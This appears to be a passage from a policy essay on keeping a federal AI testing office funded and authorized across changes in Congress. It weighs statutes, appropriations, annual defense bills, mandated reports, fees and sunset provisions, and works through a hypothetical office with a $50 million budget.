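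This defense justifies having independent experts but does not show that a foundation should pay them. Kosar thinks private fellowships do some good, but he asks why Congress relies on outsiders for brainpower it could hire itself. Private funding is also an unreliable way to make a program last, because the program can end up depending on one donor instead of one legislator. Horizon recognized this risk in 2023, when Zwetsloot said it had to raise money from a wide range of sources. Public salaries would be safer, and until Congress pays them, each office could at least disclose who funds its fellows and what they work on.

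### A statute in place of an executive order

Opponents of an agency established by statute must win a vote in Congress to close it. Lewis's data suggest that this helps agencies survive, though Congress may also be more likely to legislate for agencies that already have stronger support.

Several proposals would give federal AI work this protection. On June 25 the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November House Republicans introduced the SECURE IT Act, which would write into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing role in protecting the information technology sector (ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*). Bills like these would preserve something that already exists, which is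 easier for members to support than a new power.

Passing a statute still takes time. Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it into separate bills. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 bills had cleared the Science Committee but none had reached the House floor. A statute can also fail after it passes. The 2005 asteroid law provided no money for the duty it created, and in 2025 the Trump administration stopped climate projects that Congress had funded.

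The sponsor must also decide whether the law should expire. On the Niskanen Center podcast, Patashnik advised giving short expiry dates to programs that will soon have well-organized beneficiaries. Older people who had received dental coverage for a few years, for example, would press Congress to continue it. If the beneficiaries are scattered, he would make the program permanent or authorize it for at least ten years, because supporters take about that long to organize. An AI testing office also has scattered beneficiaries. Under the proposed three-year authorization, CAISI's funding would come up for renewal during the years when programs are most at risk.

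Congress often keeps paying for programs after their authorizations lapse, but most of that money goes to a few large ones. In fiscal 2025, 23 laws accounted for $450 billion of the roughly $500 billion total, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*. Large programs with many supporters can evidently survive a missed renewal, but it would be unsafe to assume that a small testing office could too.

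### A budget line and someone to defend it

A patron who adds money to the budget every year can make the program less dependent on her by persuading the agency to request the money itself. Europa Clipper and threat reduction became more secure this way. The program then needs a supporter on the appropriations subcommittee, preferably its chair, to oppose cuts. In November 2026, for example, Senate appropriators proposed more money and protection for staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), MeriTalk reported.

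Even a program with a regular budget line can lose its funding in any year. Stuart Kasdin compared programs by how the government paid for them and found that those funded through yearly appropriations ended soonest. Benefits that people receive automatically under permanent law lasted longer, as did tax breaks and programs with their own source of income. Science programs and grants ended relatively early, which suggests that AI testing programs may too.

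Congress could give a testing office its own income by charging developers a fee. Ten companies paying $5 million each would cover a $50 million budget. The office would then depend less on appropriators and more on the companies, which might threaten to challenge the fee whenever they disliked a result. A fee fixed in law, which no company could withhold or negotiate, would reduce this danger but be harder to pass.

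### A place in a bill that Congress passes every year

Most small bills die because nobody schedules a vote on them. A sponsor can avoid that by attaching her program to a large bill. The yearly defense authorization bill included threat reduction for decades, even in years when few members would have called a separate vote on dismantling Russian missiles.

Adding a program to a large bill helps only if the bill passes. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would also have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This would have avoided a separate fight over renewal, but it tied the renewal to a disputed plan to override state rules. In September, Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces of his package for a vote in December.

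The annual defense bill is more dependable, but opponents can use it too. Negotiators can also drop a provision from the final text, as they did with Lugar's first amendment on work in other countries. The armed services committees might favor tests for military dangers over tests for fraud or loss of control.

### Required reports and hearings

A legal duty to report gives members of Congress a regular reason to pay attention. In October two House Democrats reintroduced a bill that would create an AI task force within CISA and require it to brief two congressional committees twice a year (MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*). Such briefings cost little, but they may take place in private, and a committee with no interested member can send junior staff and not follow up.

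A public report due on a fixed date is harder to ignore, because outsiders notice when it is late. An administration can still suppress its findings, as happened with the first national climate assessment. Required reports work best if the law specifies their contents, such as the number of models tested, the serious problems found and the tests that companies refused.

Hearings are harder to guarantee. A law can require an official to appear when a committee invites him, but the next chair still decides how much time to give the subject and whether to ask difficult questions. Reports also take staff away from testing. If an office of 50 people wrote four reports a year, and each occupied five people for two months, the reports would use about 7% of the office's working time.

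### Users who would miss the program

A hospital or electricity company that relies on an office's test results has a practical reason to complain if the office closes. Patashnik thinks such groups matter more to a program's survival than its popularity when it passes, because they follow details that voters never see. The wide concern about AI in the 2026 exit poll therefore does little to guarantee that any resulting law will last.

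A sponsor can deliberately create users for a program. On October 22, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convene AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to write voluntary security standards (MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*). Companies that adopted the standards would want someone to keep updating them.

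AI developers that use a testing office might want to weaken its tests. They would have more staff to send to the office's meetings than a buyer such as a rural hospital, and they know more about their own models. The office is safer if many of its users buy AI systems rather than build them, since buyers suffer when a test misses something. Even buyers may care more about everyday reliability than about a rare catastrophe, so popular services could gradually crowd out the tests that justified the office.

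### Programs in states and other countries

When a federal program weakens, another government may continue some of its work. California, New York and Illinois have safety laws for the most advanced models. Britain's institute, which has a much larger budget than CAISI, tests models and is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits so that it can attract specialists. If CAISI closed, American officials could still learn from the British institute's results and might later hire people trained there.

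This protection is incomplete because Congress could override the state laws, and a foreign institute might not share classified findings or test models that matter mainly to the United States. Parallel programs can also make each government less willing to pay, as may have happened with British work on asteroids.

### A testing office with $50 million and one sponsor

An imaginary office in the Commerce Department tests advanced AI models. No statute establishes it. Each year its only sponsor, a representative in the majority party, adds $50 million for it to the department's budget. The department does not request this money. Half pays for 125 staff at $200,000 each, and the rest pays for computing and secure premises. House elections fall in November of years one, three and five.

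The sponsor has time for three measures. She should begin by recruiting a member of the other party who sits on the right appropriations subcommittee, because he can help with the other two. In year two, they should get the department to request the $50 million itself. A statute should come last, since it needs both chambers and the president, but she should start drafting it in year one. Suppose it passes in the summer of year three, on her partner's condition that the office may test any advanced model but cannot block its release.

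She loses her seat that November. The table shows what happens to the office with and without these measures. The amounts are invented. Each budget is drafted in the spring before it takes effect in October.

| Budget for year | Political situation when Congress drafts it | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sponsor still in office | $50 million | $50 million |
| 5 | Sponsor gone, her party still in the majority | Nothing | $50 million |
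| 6 | Same majority | Nothing | $50 million |
| 7 | Other party in the majority | Nothing | $40 million |

Without the measures, the sponsor's departure does no visible damage for almost a year because her last budget is still paying for the office. Then nobody repeats her funding request. The department could look for other money, but it has little reason to because it never asked for the office. The office has already closed by the time the majority changes in year five.

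With the measures, the department's own budget request keeps the office funded after the sponsor leaves. In year five her partner's party wins the House, which gives him more influence just as the office loses its supporters in the old majority. The new majority's leaders want savings and cut the office's budget by a fifth, to $40 million. At 3% inflation, that would buy what $33.5 million bought in year one. The office has fewer people, but the secretary cannot close it without a vote in Congress.

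The plan could still go wrong. If the sponsor's partner has a 14% chance of leaving at each of the elections in years three and five, there is a 26% chance that he too will be gone after both, though a wave in his party's favor would make this less likely. If he left, the office would keep its legal duties but might have nobody to resist a much larger cut. And if the statute had not passed before the election in year three, the sponsor would have had only the lame-duck session to finish it.

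A hostile president would be a greater danger than either election. The president could stop requesting the money, appoint a director who opposed the work, or keep bad results secret. The three measures do little to prevent this. If the sponsor could add one more sentence to the statute, it should require the office to publish its results every year.

### The case against making a program hard to end

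Anyone who designs a program to survive a change of majority is trying to limit what later voters can change. That is harder to defend in AI than in most fields, because a sensible rule may be useless within a few years. The FRONTIER Act, for example, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one at the threshold would need only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations five years later. The law would not cover that model, but companies would still have to file paperwork for larger models that were no longer a concern.

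Kasdin argues that yearly appropriations let the government stop programs that work badly and pay for new needs, and that politicians are too eager to lock funds away. Patashnik agrees that a program's durability matters less than whether it works.

One measure is to review agencies regularly. Texas has reviewed roughly 600 agencies since 1977, abolishing 42 (about 7%) and consolidating 54, according to the National Taxpayers Union, which favors a federal version. Review therefore need not destroy useful agencies. H.R. 489, a bill in Congress, would put every federal agency on a review schedule of at least 12 years and abolish it unless Congress voted to keep it. But Congress often misses deadlines even for programs that most members support, as it did with the pandemic law, so a small testing office could be abolished under H.R. 489 because Congress didn't get around to voting.

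Supporters of durable programs can reply that Congress should protect the capacity to test AI models but keep rules easy to change. That capacity includes staff, data, computers and skill. A government will want it whether it later decides to regulate AI strictly, lightly or not at all, so keeping it gives future voters more choices. Those choices can be lost for a long time, since supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment have tried and failed to restore it for more than 20 years. Rules, by contrast, can carry early expiry dates or leave the details to an agency.

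Some current bills make this separation. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a Republican bill introduced in November, would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks that involve AI, but give it no power to regulate. In Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the override of state laws would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

The history of other programs only partly supports the reply. The threat reduction program kept its staff when it moved from Soviet missiles to dangerous germs, so a durable program can change its task. But Congress took about five years to accept Lugar's proposal to let the program work in other countries without tight limits. An AI office that had to wait that long for permission to test a new kind of system would be of little use.

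Congress can shorten the wait by writing broad duties into law, but courts may object, as the Supreme Court did to the EPA's climate plan for existing power plants. In a testing statute, Congress should therefore name the serious harms it is concerned about, such as help with biological weapons, and state plainly that the testing office may change its tests and decide which models to examine.

Capacity is also less durable than the reply assumes. Congress can create 125 posts but cannot make good engineers stay when AI companies pay far more. Test results also soon lose much of their value. A law can, however, preserve an office with secure computers, legal access to models and enough flexibility on pay to keep hiring.

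Rules that are open to revision are also open to capture by the companies they regulate, because AI companies will attend every meeting about a threshold and most of the people a rule protects will not. Expiry dates also favor companies. They would lobby to renew the three-year override of state laws, so it might last much longer, but no group as organized would defend an expiring safety duty. Congress could reduce this advantage by providing that if a threshold expires without a vote, the agency's latest published revision takes effect. This would replace the outdated number and keep the duty to test in force.
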